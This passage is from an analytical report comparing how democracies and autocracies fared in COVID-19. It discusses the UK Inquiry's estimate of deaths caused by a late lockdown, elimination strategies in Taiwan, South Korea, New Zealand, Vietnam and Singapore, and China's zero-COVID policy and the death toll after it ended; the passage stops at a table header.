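This is evidence against the belief that coercion makes autocracies better at keeping people at home, but it has several other possible explanations. The most important is fear, because many people stayed home before anyone ordered them to. Wood and colleagues estimated transmission in ten European countries and found that it had dropped sharply before every national lockdown they examined. Lighter restrictions caused some of that drop, but private caution probably contributed too. Fear could also create a false difference between regime types. If autocracies closed down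 before their first case, as Chiplunkar and Das found, their citizens faced strict rules when they had little reason to be afraid. Democracies often imposed the same rules when hospitals were already filling up. Movement would then fall further in democracies even if people everywhere were equally obedient.

Income could have a similar effect, because democracies are richer on average and people with office jobs and savings can stay home more easily than street traders. Enforcement also matters, since a strict decree may change little if the government has few police or inspectors. If weak enforcement explains the finding, it would not show that people under autocracy are less willing to cooperate.

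The phone data also have gaps. In poor countries, smartphone owners are richer than most of the population and better able to stay home. Google's figures therefore probably overstate the fall in movement there, which would make the gap that Chen and colleagues found look smaller than it was. Leaving out mainland China, where Google's services are blocked, has the opposite effect, because the state enforced its lockdowns more forcefully there than anywhere else. The result may hold for the average autocracy but not for China.

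*Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) estimates how much restrictions slowed the virus, without using phone data. In the first wave, restrictions worked better in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France. All of these countries except Singapore are democracies. The study covers 40 countries that differ in many ways, and its results suggest that democracy explains at most part of the variation.

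Other researchers tested directly whether regime type or trust in government changed the effect of strict rules, using averages through 10 December 2020 for as many as 162 countries and trust surveys from 86. They concluded that strictness went with better results in autocracies than in democracies, and that trust made no difference. However, each additional point of stringency in their data also went with about 88 more confirmed cases per million people. Lockdowns can hardly have caused those infections. Governments tightened the rules when outbreaks got worse, and averages over the whole year cannot separate that reaction from the effect of the rules. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether lockdowns work better in autocracies.

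### Emergency powers and their abuse

By May 2020 more than 100 countries had adopted emergency laws that harmed democratic processes in some way. V-Dem estimated that as many as 82 countries faced a medium or considerable risk of lasting damage to their democracy. It distinguished ordinary restrictions, which democratic standards allow in an emergency, from violations such as measures without a time limit, abusive enforcement, and restrictions on the media. In the Philippines, for example, the authorities used health checkpoints and quarantine rules to detain opposition activists and environmental campaigners.

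V-Dem's researchers found no correlation between such practices and better public health outcomes. Some abuses may still have prevented infections, and some governments may have committed more abuses because their outbreaks were worse. But the finding does not support the argument that a government must set democratic standards aside to save lives, and arresting environmental campaigners seems unlikely to slow a virus.

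Grogan and Donald, who edited a 2022 handbook on law and the pandemic, found that regime type predicted neither the form of a country's response nor its success. Hungary's government took disproportionate powers, yet the country suffered very high mortality. New Zealand and Taiwan also used emergency powers, but under strong democratic oversight. Governing without a formal emergency was not always safer. India and Turkey declared none, but their governments used ordinary laws with few checks.

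Grogan and Donald argue that oversight improved the health response. When legislatures, courts and campaigners can question a restriction, the government can adjust it and the public is more likely to accept it. In Taiwan and Singapore, developers changed contact-tracing apps after people objected to the loss of privacy, and the changes encouraged more people to use them. Singapore's example suggests that an autocracy can also benefit from listening to complaints if it allows them.

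### The United Kingdom's delay

The United Kingdom is the best-documented case of a democracy that acted late. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March 2020. A week later the government told people with a fever or a persistent dry cough to isolate themselves. It introduced voluntary restrictions for the wider public on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

The UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry judged the country's response "too little, too late" in November 2025, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The Inquiry thought the UK might have avoided a lockdown if voluntary measures, such as social distancing and isolating whole households, had begun before 16 March. It considered a lockdown inevitable once the government had missed that chance, and attributed about 23,000 deaths in England to imposing it a week too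 late.

The causes the Inquiry identified lay mostly inside the government. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the UK's four governments failed to appreciate the threat in early 2020, that the health department gave "misleading assurances", and that officials widely believed the country was well prepared. The BMA, the doctors' association, reports in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* that the Inquiry also described a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the center of government. These explanations have little to do with slow debate or entrenched rights. The health department's assurances look more like the failing that Sen's argument associates with autocracies, where subordinates keep bad news from their leaders.

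### How many deaths did the delay cause?

The Inquiry's figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They built a model of transmission in England's seven health regions and fitted it to data on deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in blood samples. They then changed the date of the lockdown and ran the model again:

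| Scenario | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown a week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual timing | 48,600 | not applicable |
| Lockdown a week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A week can matter this much because infections multiply. If they double every five days, a seven-day delay multiplies them by 2^(7/5), or about 2.6. Extending a lockdown has a smaller effect, since infections are already falling by then. In the model, ending the first lockdown two weeks later resulted in 8,300 fewer deaths by 2 December.

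The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 is the difference between 48,600 and 25,600, but the interval for the earlier lockdown implies anything from about 10,000 to 33,000. The estimate also covers only the period up to 1 July. Knock and colleagues warned that, unless the government also brought its autumn restrictions forward, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have been immune.

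The Inquiry's summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction of 23,000 deaths. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* criticized this wording as too certain. The regulator had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure is therefore an estimate of the deaths caused by delaying both sets of measures by a week, not the lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied that "established" was too definite. He said the finding that the lockdown came too late rested on all the evidence, and that the original paper had not made the assumption about voluntary measures clear.

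Wood and colleagues object to the model itself, which let people's rate of contact change direction only at 12 dates, chosen to match government decisions. They argue that transmission should fall steeply after a lockdown and then recover somewhat, as infections die out in locked-down households but continue among key workers. A model too rigid to follow this movement can place the peak of infections too late. Two of them rebuilt the model with a more flexible curve and changed several of its assumptions about the course of the disease. Their version showed infections in England already falling before 23 March.

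They reached the same result by another method, working backward from daily deaths. The time from infection to death varies, with a median of about 23 days, so the deaths on any one day come from infections spread over several weeks. A statistical model can estimate the pattern of infections that best explains the deaths. A large survey in England, which asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, also put the peak in infections before the lockdown. In the ten countries they studied, infections began to fall at the time of a lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second.

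Sweden, which never ordered its people to stay home, is another test case. Modelers at Imperial College London, where Ferguson's group is based, had predicted about 35,000 deaths there in the first wave if the whole population practiced social distancing without a full lockdown, but fewer than 6,000 people died.

Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns made infections fall faster, but doubt that they were worth the cost. They estimate that Britain's restrictions could have saved at most three million years of life, and conservatively put the extra borrowing and lost economic activity at £1 trillion. That comes to more than £300,000 per year of life saved, over ten times what the health service normally accepts when it approves a drug. The comparison is rough because, as they acknowledge, some of the economic damage would have happened under any policy. It is still a reason not to treat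 the strictest response as the best.

Other critics dismissed the Inquiry's number outright. UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible", citing a review of many studies that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. But an average over many countries and dates cannot show how many deaths England would have prevented by locking down a week earlier, while infections were multiplying. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complained that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. The regulator's letter largely supports their complaint about the wording.

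The figure of 23,000 is too uncertain to rely on heavily, but the case that Britain acted late does not depend on it. If infections were falling before 23 March, then voluntary measures and private caution had already reduced transmission substantially, and starting them a week sooner would still have prevented many infections. The criticism by Wood and colleagues therefore mainly challenges the claim that Britain needed compulsory measures. On that point they are close to the Inquiry, which also thought earlier voluntary measures might have been enough.

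## Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand, compared with Vietnam and Singapore

Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand are the usual counterexamples to the claim that autocracies had an advantage. All three kept deaths very low through 2021, and Taiwan and South Korea did so without a national lockdown. Taiwan and New Zealand pursued elimination, trying to keep the virus out at the border and stamp out any spread inside the country. South Korea's government never announced that goal, so Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, count it among the countries that only suppressed the virus, though very tightly. A lockdown meant to eliminate the virus, they explain, lasts a few weeks, until tests find no more spread, and the government can then lift it without an immediate resurgence. A lockdown meant to suppress it only slows the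 spread, so people live with restrictions of varying strictness for much longer.

### Taiwan: border checks, masks and phones

On 31 December 2019, the day Taiwan's government emailed WHO, its health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to examine passengers. Taiwan activated a command center that coordinated the ministries on 20 January 2020, a day before its first confirmed case. The center drew powers from a law on communicable diseases that legislators had strengthened after SARS. A special act of February 2020 also let its commander take any measures necessary to control the disease.

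Taiwan's government banned the export of masks on 24 January and took over their distribution. From 6 February people bought them at pharmacies with their health insurance cards, and at first each person could buy two a week. The card recorded each purchase, so nobody could collect a second ration elsewhere. The government also paid for new production lines, and output rose about tenfold by May.

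From 19 March Taiwan barred most foreigners and required everyone else who arrived to quarantine for 14 days. Many did so at home under what officials called a digital fence. Phone companies estimated each phone's location from its signals to nearby masts. If the phone moved away or went dead, the system alerted the police and local officials, who called or visited. The fine for breaking quarantine was up to NT$1 million (about US$33,000). People who completed it could claim NT$1,000 a day in compensation.

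Taiwan then went more than 250 days without a local case, until December 2020. In response to a larger outbreak in May 2021, the government closed schools and entertainment venues for about two months but still did not order people to stay home. The group averages that Boyd and colleagues report imply that Taiwan had about 6 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected in 2020 and 2021, after adjustment for age.

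The Omicron variant ended this run in the spring of 2022, and the government gave up elimination. Roughly a quarter of people aged 75 and over had not yet received two vaccine doses. Supplies had been short in early 2021, and afterward many older people feared side effects more than a virus they had never encountered. Official COVID-19 deaths rose from about 850 at the end of 2021 to about 15,000 a year later. Registered deaths from 2020 to 2023 were roughly 6 percent above a straight-line extension of the 2015–2019 trend. That estimate of excess deaths is probably too high, because an aging population has more deaths each year than a straight line predicts.

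The system also intruded on privacy and separated families. For months in 2020, Taiwan kept out many children with one Taiwanese and one Chinese parent because the children held Chinese papers. In 2021 a judge disclosed that police had tried to use contact-tracing text messages in a criminal investigation, although the government had promised to use them only against the epidemic.

### South Korea: tests and tracing

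South Korea built its system after a failure in 2015, when a traveler brought in MERS, a deadlier coronavirus. It infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals. Legislators then amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act so that health officials could obtain a patient's phone location, card payments and camera footage without a warrant. The law also required them to publish where patients had been. Another reform let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency.

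On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials called test makers to a meeting in Seoul and promised them quick approval. They approved the first test on 4 February. Two weeks later a large outbreak began in a church in Daegu, and the government obtained a list of more than 200,000 church members and checked them for symptoms. Hospitals and local authorities set up drive-through testing, and laboratories were soon handling about 15,000 tests a day. New cases fell from 909 on 29 February to fewer than 100 a day by mid-March. In April the country held a parliamentary election on schedule, with a turnout of 66 percent.

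The published itineraries were detailed enough for neighbors and colleagues to identify some patients. In May 2020 an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs, some of them gay clubs, put people at risk of being outed to their families and employers. Officials used phone mast records to find more than 10,000 people who had been nearby. After complaints, the city offered anonymous tests and the government published fewer details. The Constitutional Court upheld the data collection law in 2024.

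South Korea also dropped most of its controls during the Omicron wave. It recorded more than 600,000 cases on one day in March 2022 and lifted nearly all distancing rules a month later. The national statistics office attributed 31,280 deaths to COVID-19 that year, and total deaths were 17 percent higher than in 2021. The straight-line method used above for Taiwan gives excess mortality of roughly 8 percent for 2020 to 2023, again probably an overestimate. Most South Koreans over 60 had received a booster before the wave, so low vaccination among older people cannot be the only reason Taiwan's record deteriorated.

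### New Zealand: elimination behind a closed border

New Zealand had little experience with such epidemics, and its pandemic plans, like those elsewhere, had assumed that the virus would spread. The government closed the border to most non-citizens on 19 March 2020 and imposed a strict lockdown on 25 March, before anyone in the country had died of COVID-19. By 8 June, the country had no known active cases and the government lifted all domestic restrictions. PHCC, a public health research center at the University of Otago, compared the six island countries in the OECD and found that New Zealand's restrictions had the lowest median stringency from 2020 to 2022.

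New Zealand's border controls made this possible. From 9 April 2020, nearly all arrivals spent 14 days in managed isolation (Jack and Corich, *Rapid Assessment of MIQ*). The government first used military facilities, then hotels, and eventually ran 32 sites. Parliament passed a COVID-19 law that May to support isolation orders. The High Court later ruled that the first nine days of the lockdown had lacked a proper legal basis, although it considered the restrictions justified.

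Rooms in New Zealand's managed isolation and quarantine (MIQ) system were scarce, so citizens abroad competed for places and some missed births and funerals. The Chief Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the state, received more than 270 about the booking system and investigated it. According to the University of Waikato's *The High Court and the Ombudsman have found fault with NZ's MIQ*, in April 2022 the High Court found a breach of citizens' right to enter their own country, though it accepted that border controls were justified. By then the government had largely dismantled the system, so the ruling came too late for most of the people affected.

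New Zealand gave up trying to eliminate the virus after the Delta variant reached Auckland in August 2021. Omicron spread widely in early 2022, when most adults had received two vaccine doses. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, put excess mortality for 2020 to 2023 at 2.0 percent, or about 2,850 deaths. Their earlier estimate was 0.7 percent, but the new census found fewer old people than statisticians had assumed, which lowered the number of expected deaths. The result also depends on the year the baseline starts. Starting in 2016 instead of 2014 gives 316 fewer deaths than expected, while starting in 2011 gives about 4,070 more than expected. All of these estimates are far below the 10 percent for the United Kingdom and 11 percent for the United States that The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, reported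 for the same period.

### The Royal Commission's findings

A Royal Commission, New Zealand's most formal kind of public inquiry, examined the response in two phases. The first reported in November 2024. By then a coalition critical of the earlier government was in power, and it appointed new commissioners to look more closely at lockdowns and vaccine mandates between February 2021 and October 2022. They still judged the response a success. Their report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, March 2026), concludes that elimination saved many lives, but that the government did not adapt early enough to later variants.

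Auckland's lockdown in 2021 lasted 107 days. Ministers had not prepared a strategy to replace elimination, and the rules meant to follow the lockdown were not ready when they decided to end it. The Spinoff reported that the commission's first phase found that Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern hinted at a change on 4 October without clearly naming the new goal. Better planning might have ended the lockdown four to six weeks sooner. The commissioners added that ministers might have made much the same decisions anyway, since Delta would also have done harm if it had spread freely.

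They were more critical of the vaccine mandates, some of which came too late, lasted too long or covered too many people. The High Court had found it unlawful to include family carers. The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns* reports that almost 25 percent of education workers who declined vaccination were out of work in July 2024, compared with 11 percent of those who accepted it early. Ministers had assumed people would return to their jobs once the mandates ended, and nobody monitored whether they did.

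The commissioners recommended that a future government present elimination as temporary from the outset. According to Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues in *Covid-19 Inquiry*, they also wanted an outside trigger for regular reviews of strategy, such as a duty to report to parliament or an independent board. While elimination is working, ministers have little reason to plan for when it stops, and these proposals address that weakness.

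The government replied on 29 July 2026. The National Party's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 63 recommendations from both phases in some form, but only 21 in full. The government declined to write a separate pandemic law, which the commissioners had wanted as a protection for basic rights, and chose to review the Health Act instead. However, it promised to publish the advice behind major restrictions on individual rights within five working days.

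Two points remain in dispute. Health Minister Simeon Brown said the Commission had found that restrictions lasted longer than necessary "against public health advice". This was true of five extra days that Auckland spent at the strictest level, but the commissioners judged that lockdown decisions had, on the whole, closely followed health advice. They also criticized officials for not giving ministers full advice against mandates for 12- to 17-year-olds, but the health ministry has since said that ministers received it in early 2022.

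### Vietnam and Singapore

Vietnam, a one-party state with a long land border with China, had one of the best records in the world in 2020. It stopped flights from China on 1 February and sealed off Son Loi, a commune of about 10,000 people, on 13 February, when the country had only 16 known cases. Officials traced the contacts of patients' contacts and sent many people to quarantine in army camps. A national lockdown in April lasted about three weeks. Vietnam reported no deaths until 31 July and only 35 by the end of the year.

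The Delta variant then overwhelmed Vietnam's system. In July 2021, when fewer than 1 percent of the population had received two vaccine doses, the government locked down Ho Chi Minh City, and in August it sent soldiers to enforce the order and deliver food. In October the government abandoned its attempt to stop every outbreak. By the end of the year, the official death toll had passed 30,000. Vietnam does not publish complete death records, so researchers cannot properly check this count against excess mortality.

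Like New Zealand, Vietnam rationed its citizens' return from abroad. Officials took bribes for places on repatriation flights, and in 2023 a court in Hanoi tried 54 people and gave four of them life sentences. But while the flights were running, would-be passengers had no independent court or ombudsman to turn to.

Singapore used much the same tools as Taiwan, including quarantine orders, digital tracing and widespread mask wearing. It also imposed a lockdown, from 7 April to 1 June 2020, under a temporary law that parliament passed in a single day. Its worst failure was in the crowded dormitories that housed more than 300,000 foreign workers. By December 2020 nearly half of these workers had caught the virus, though few died because most were young. The workers could not vote and had little public voice. The government confined them to their dormitories for long periods and kept special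 limits on their movement well after the rest of the population could move freely again.

In January 2021 Singapore's government admitted that police could use data from its tracing app in criminal investigations, contrary to earlier assurances. Parliament then limited this use to serious crimes. That June, ministers announced a plan to live with the virus and eased restrictions as vaccination spread. Deaths rose in the fall, but the age-adjusted excess death rate for 2020 and 2021 was only about 7 per 100,000, based on Boyd and colleagues' averages.

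Taiwan, South Korea, Vietnam and Singapore acted in January or February 2020, and New Zealand acted before the virus had spread widely. All five controlled their borders, tested early, traced contacts, and isolated infected people and their contacts. All but New Zealand had dealt with SARS or MERS. *Evaluating different national strategies to contain the COVID-19 pandemic before mass vaccination* provides evidence for early control. It found that countries that used the textbook methods of epidemic control had at most 100 deaths per million people, while those that repeatedly tightened and eased restrictions typically had 500 to more than 2,000.

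The countries differed most in the force they used and in how people could challenge it. Vietnam relied on soldiers and sealed districts, while Taiwan and South Korea mostly used surveillance backed by fines. New Zealanders challenged their government in court. But the democracies did not consistently correct their strategy faster. Singapore was the first of the five to plan an exit, and Vietnam and New Zealand changed course around October 2021. New Zealand did so less than two months into its Delta outbreak, while Vietnam took about five months and had far more deaths by then. Taiwan waited until 2022, but the delay did little harm while the virus stayed out.

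### Did islands have it easy?

Taiwan, New Zealand and Singapore are islands, and South Korea is nearly one, since its only land border is the closed one with North Korea. Boyd and colleagues found an average excess of 65 deaths per 100,000 in 48 island countries in 2020 and 2021, against 194 in 145 other countries. Geography clearly helped, but it cannot explain the differences among islands. PHCC's comparison of the six in the OECD gives these results:

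| Country | Start of intensive border controls | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | March 2020 | 20 |
| Australia | March 2020 | 137 |
| Iceland | March 2020 | 137 |
| Japan | April 2020 | 226 |
| Ireland | April 2020 | 229 |
| United Kingdom | June 2020 | 390 |

All six countries are rich democracies, so regime type cannot explain the differences between them. Lockdowns cannot explain them either, because Iceland and Japan never imposed one. The order fits the view that early border controls saved lives, though six countries are too few to prove it. Britain also had far more travelers than New Zealand in early 2020, and a border closure in March would probably have been too late to keep the virus out, because it was already spreading there. Ireland would have had to coordinate border controls with the United Kingdom, because the two share a land border.

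Being an island did not guarantee poorer countries a low death rate. Excess deaths averaged 114 per 100,000 in the Caribbean and 34 in Oceania outside Australia and New Zealand, where many governments kept their borders shut for two years. Among islands that closed their borders completely, those with longer closures tended to have fewer deaths, but mainland countries showed no such relationship. In the 19 islands with data on corruption, the link with border closures was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for corruption. Well-run governments may have kept their borders closed for longer and also done many other things better.

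Boyd and colleagues' most striking comparison is less persuasive. The five places they class as pursuing elimination (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) had on average slightly fewer deaths than expected, while all other countries had an excess of 167 per 100,000. But the list leaves out Vietnam, which pursued much the same policy until it failed against the Delta variant. The data also end in 2021, before the waves of infection that followed the end of elimination in Taiwan and China.

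A 2026 preprint, *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional*, tests whether democracy had the same link with deaths on islands as elsewhere. It compares 2019 scores on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index with age-adjusted excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, adjusting for income, population and pandemic preparedness scores. It uses the cube root of each country's excess death rate to keep a few very high rates from dominating the results. Across 29 islands, each extra 0.1 on the democracy index was associated with a cube root that was 0.59 lower. Across 134 other countries, the difference was only 0.05, which could easily be chance.

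If a country with 64 excess deaths per 100,000 people (cube root 4) had a democracy score 0.1 higher, the model would predict about 40 if it were an island and about 62 if it were not. The difference between islands and other countries remained when the researchers removed any single country from the data, and when they adjusted for world region.

One interpretation is that a sea border gives governments the option of keeping a virus out, and that democracies made better use of it. But the sample of islands is small, and Taiwan is presumably missing from the adjusted results because it has no preparedness score. The researchers also left corruption out of this model, partly because they regard clean government as one way democracy saves lives. If clean government has other origins, the model overstates democracy's effect. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Singapore, an autocracy,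 had little corruption and few deaths.

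## China's zero-COVID policy, from containment to collapse

China, with a population of 1.41 billion, pursued elimination for longer than Taiwan, New Zealand or Vietnam. Its zero-COVID policy aimed to stop every outbreak through testing, tracing, quarantine and lockdown. After the Delta variant arrived in the summer of 2021, officials called the policy "dynamic" zero-COVID. They accepted that outbreaks would happen but required local governments to bring cases back to zero each time. The policy kept deaths very low for almost three years. The government abruptly dropped it in December 2022, and most of the population caught the virus within about five weeks.

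### How the system worked

Officials usually discovered an outbreak through a single positive test. They traced the person's contacts, and often the contacts' contacts, and quarantined them in hotels or purpose-built centers, for 14 days or more in the early years. People who tested positive went to a hospital or a temporary isolation site even if they had no symptoms. Health workers then tested the whole district or city, sometimes every day.

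To test so many people, laboratories mixed samples from about ten people in one tube and retested those ten only if the mixture was positive. If one person in 1,000 carries the virus, this method finds that person with 110 tests: 100 for the mixed tubes and 10 for the people in the positive one. In May 2020 Wuhan tested nearly ten million residents in under three weeks and found 300 infections, all without symptoms.

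Officials controlled everyday movement through smartphone health codes. Each user's code was green, yellow or red, depending on their travel, contacts and test results, and people needed a green code to enter stations, offices and shops. By 2022 many cities also required a negative test from the past two or three days. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou abused the system by turning the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from protesting over frozen bank deposits. The city later punished five officials.

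Residents' committees, which help run urban neighborhoods in China, did much of the enforcement. Together with volunteers and party members, they guarded the gates of housing compounds, called people out for tests and delivered food to those who could not leave. Few other governments had people to do this work on nearly every street.

The Communist Party punished officials who let the virus spread. It dismissed the party chiefs of Wuhan and the surrounding province in February 2020 and disciplined 26 officials during an outbreak in Xi'an in December 2021. Officials risked less by imposing an unnecessary lockdown. On 1 January 2022 a heavily pregnant woman in Xi'an lost her baby after a hospital kept her waiting outside because her negative test was a few hours out of date. The authorities punished hospital managers only after the story had spread online.

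### Two good years

China reported 4,820 COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) reports a modeled estimate of about 17,900 excess deaths for those years, with a range from 7,540 to 30,100. Even the top of that range is only about two deaths per 100,000 people. Many of the deaths occurred in Wuhan, where deaths from all causes in three districts were 56 percent higher than expected in the first quarter of 2020.

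Outside Wuhan, the restrictions probably prevented deaths from causes other than COVID-19. *Short- and Medium-Term Impacts of Lockdowns on Non-COVID-19 Mortality in China* (2021) used death registries covering 300 million people and found that mortality from these causes fell by 4.6 percent during the strict measures and was down by 12.5 percent after they loosened. Masks, distancing, cleaner air and lighter traffic may all have contributed.

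China's economy also recovered, growing by about 2 percent over 2020 despite shrinking by 6.8 percent in the first quarter. World output fell by about 3 percent that year. In 2021, China's economy grew by more than 8 percent. China kept its borders almost closed, but most Chinese people spent little of these two years under lockdown. At the end of 2021, China was the strongest example for people who believed that autocracies had an advantage.

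### Why Omicron changed the balance

Omicron spread faster than earlier variants and partly escaped immunity from vaccines. *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimated that early in Shanghai's outbreak of March 2022, each infected person passed the virus to an average of 3.4 others. To stop such an outbreak from growing, controls must prevent at least about 71 percent of those infections (1 − 1/3.4). China could still achieve this, but only with longer and more frequent lockdowns.

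Reopening was dangerous mainly because so many of China's oldest people lacked protection. By 17 March 2022, 87.9 percent of the population had completed a first course of vaccination, but only 50.7 percent of people over 80 had, and 19.7 percent of that age group had received a booster, according to *Assessing the feasibility of sustaining SARS-CoV-2 local containment in China*. Most rich countries had vaccinated their oldest people first, but China had begun with adults under 60, partly because the early trials included few older people. Many older people then hesitated to get vaccinated, as in Taiwan, so the success of elimination probably weakened demand for vaccines.

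Hong Kong's Omicron wave showed the risk mainland China faced. Hong Kong had also kept the virus out for two years, and only 49 percent of its residents over 60 had two vaccine doses before March 2022. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared reported deaths during the worst 52 days of the early Omicron waves. Hong Kong had 1,166 deaths per million people, compared with 345 in the United States and 137 in Australia, where 90 percent of people over 60 had two doses.

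Better vaccines were available abroad. China's main vaccines protected less well against Omicron than against earlier variants, but the government authorized foreign mRNA vaccines on the mainland only for expatriates (Fung, Liang and colleagues, *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, 2026). The Chinese company Fosun already held the rights to sell one of them.

Xi Jinping had also made the policy a matter of loyalty. For two years state media had presented it as proof that China's system valued life more than America's did. In May 2022 the party's top leaders told officials to fight anyone who doubted or rejected it. When WHO's director-general called zero-COVID unsustainable that month, Chinese platforms removed his remarks. Local officials therefore had two reasons to be strict, since either an outbreak or visible doubt could end their careers.

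### Shanghai and the lost months

In March 2022, before the worst lockdown began, some Chinese experts sent a detailed reopening plan to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ignoring experts, China’s sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (2023), an Associated Press investigation based on internal documents and more than 20 interviews. Discussion of the plan stopped when the Shanghai outbreak grew and Xi had the city locked down. Experts then stopped talking publicly about an exit.

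Shanghai, a city of 25 million, had tried to contain outbreaks by closing individual buildings. At the end of March its government announced a lockdown of a few days for each half of the city, but most residents stayed confined until 1 June. Many ran short of food, and officials at first separated infected children from their parents. Between 1 March and 22 April China reported more than 500,000 local infections, about 93 percent of them in Shanghai. The lockdown eventually stopped the outbreak. Li Qiang, the Shanghai party chief who had overseen it, became China's second-ranking leader that October.

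The party congress due in October made it politically difficult to change the policy. "Everybody waits for the party congress," one medical expert told reporters. On 13 October, three days before the congress opened, a man hung banners from a Beijing bridge demanding food instead of tests and calling for Xi's removal, and the police arrested him. The economy grew by only 3 percent that year, against a government target of about 5.5 percent.

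After the congress, some experts spoke up. Wu Zunyou, chief epidemiologist at China's Center for Disease Control, wrote in an internal document of 28 October that Beijing's city government had imposed controls with "no scientific basis". In the same document, he called the central government's policy "absolutely correct". Zhong Nanshan, who had announced in January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people, wrote to Xi that zero-COVID could not last and urged a gradual reopening.

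### From the twenty measures to the exit wave

On 11 November the government announced 20 changes to the policy. They cut the time close contacts had to spend in a quarantine center from seven days to five, still followed by three days at home, and ended the tracing of contacts' contacts. But Xi made clear that zero-COVID would continue. Local governments could not tell whether to lock down or open up, and some changed their rules from one day to the next. Reported infections rose to a record of about 40,000 a day in late November.

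On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Much of the city had been under restrictions for more than three months. Many Chinese people believed that barriers or locked doors had trapped the residents or delayed the firefighters, which the authorities denied. Over the following days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and students protested on many campuses. Some held up blank sheets of paper to represent what censors would not let them write. Others called on Xi to resign. The Los Angeles Times report describes the demonstrations as the most direct challenge to the party's power since the 1989 protests.

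The police soon cleared the streets, but references to zero-COVID disappeared from government statements. Sun Chunlan, the vice premier in charge of the response, told medical experts within days that the state would "walk briskly" away from the policy. On 7 December the health authorities announced ten measures that ended most compulsory testing, central quarantine and health-code checks. Public health experts had little direct say in the final decision, and a former official of the Center for Disease Control said that "even three days' notice would have been good."

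State employees told the reporters that the protests had been the "trigger". However, Omicron was already spreading widely, the costs were rising, and Xi had ordered adjustments two weeks before the fire. The protests more likely determined when and how abruptly zero-COVID ended than whether it would end.

China's exit wave, the surge in infections after strict controls ended, was very fast. The Center for Disease Control followed 420,000 people in 22 provinces, and its results suggest that about 90 percent of the population caught the virus between 16 December and 19 January. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine, hospitals turned ambulances away and crematoriums worked around the clock. The speed of the wave suggests that few people had immunity from earlier infections, which is evidence against a large hidden epidemic in 2020 and 2021.

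### How many people died?

In December China disbanded its national testing system and changed its definition of a COVID-19 death twice. At first it counted only deaths from respiratory failure caused directly by the virus, a definition WHO's Michael Ryan called "extremely narrow". The government reported a few dozen deaths in the first month, then about 60,000 hospital deaths up to 12 January. Its count reached about 81,000 by the end of January and 121,000 by early May. The government has not published the national death registrations needed to calculate excess mortality directly, so researchers have estimated it from other data.

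In *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated excess deaths from university obituaries and internet searches. Three universities, two in Beijing and one in Harbin, publish a notice for every current or retired employee who dies. Their notices recorded 203 deaths in December and January, and in Beijing the December number was about five times the expected one. Searches for words such as "crematorium" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose and fell with the obituaries. The researchers assumed that searches and deaths had the same relationship everywhere, so if searches in a province grew half as much as in the reference region, they estimated half the percentage increase in deaths. They then multiplied each province's increase by its expected deaths to get the excess. In Beijing, an estimated increase of 230 percent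 over the expected 16,399 deaths meant about 37,700 extra deaths.

In *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Huang, Li and Yin also used Baidu searches, but for mourning and funerals. In *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023*, Jha, Brown and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,004 adults about deaths in their families and found that death rates among relatives over 60 had roughly doubled in December and January. About 675,000 people of that age die in China in a normal month, so a doubling for two months means about 1.35 million extra deaths.

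Du and colleagues estimated COVID-19 deaths instead of excess mortality. They ran a simulation 1,000 times, using the infection survey and giving each infected person a risk of death based on age and vaccination. He, Li and Quan (2025) tracked 10,705 academicians, legislators and party leaders over 65, whose deaths China announces publicly. *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that deaths among the men aged 85 and over rose 16-fold in the worst week.

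| Study | Main evidence | Estimated deaths, millions (range) | Per 100,000 people |
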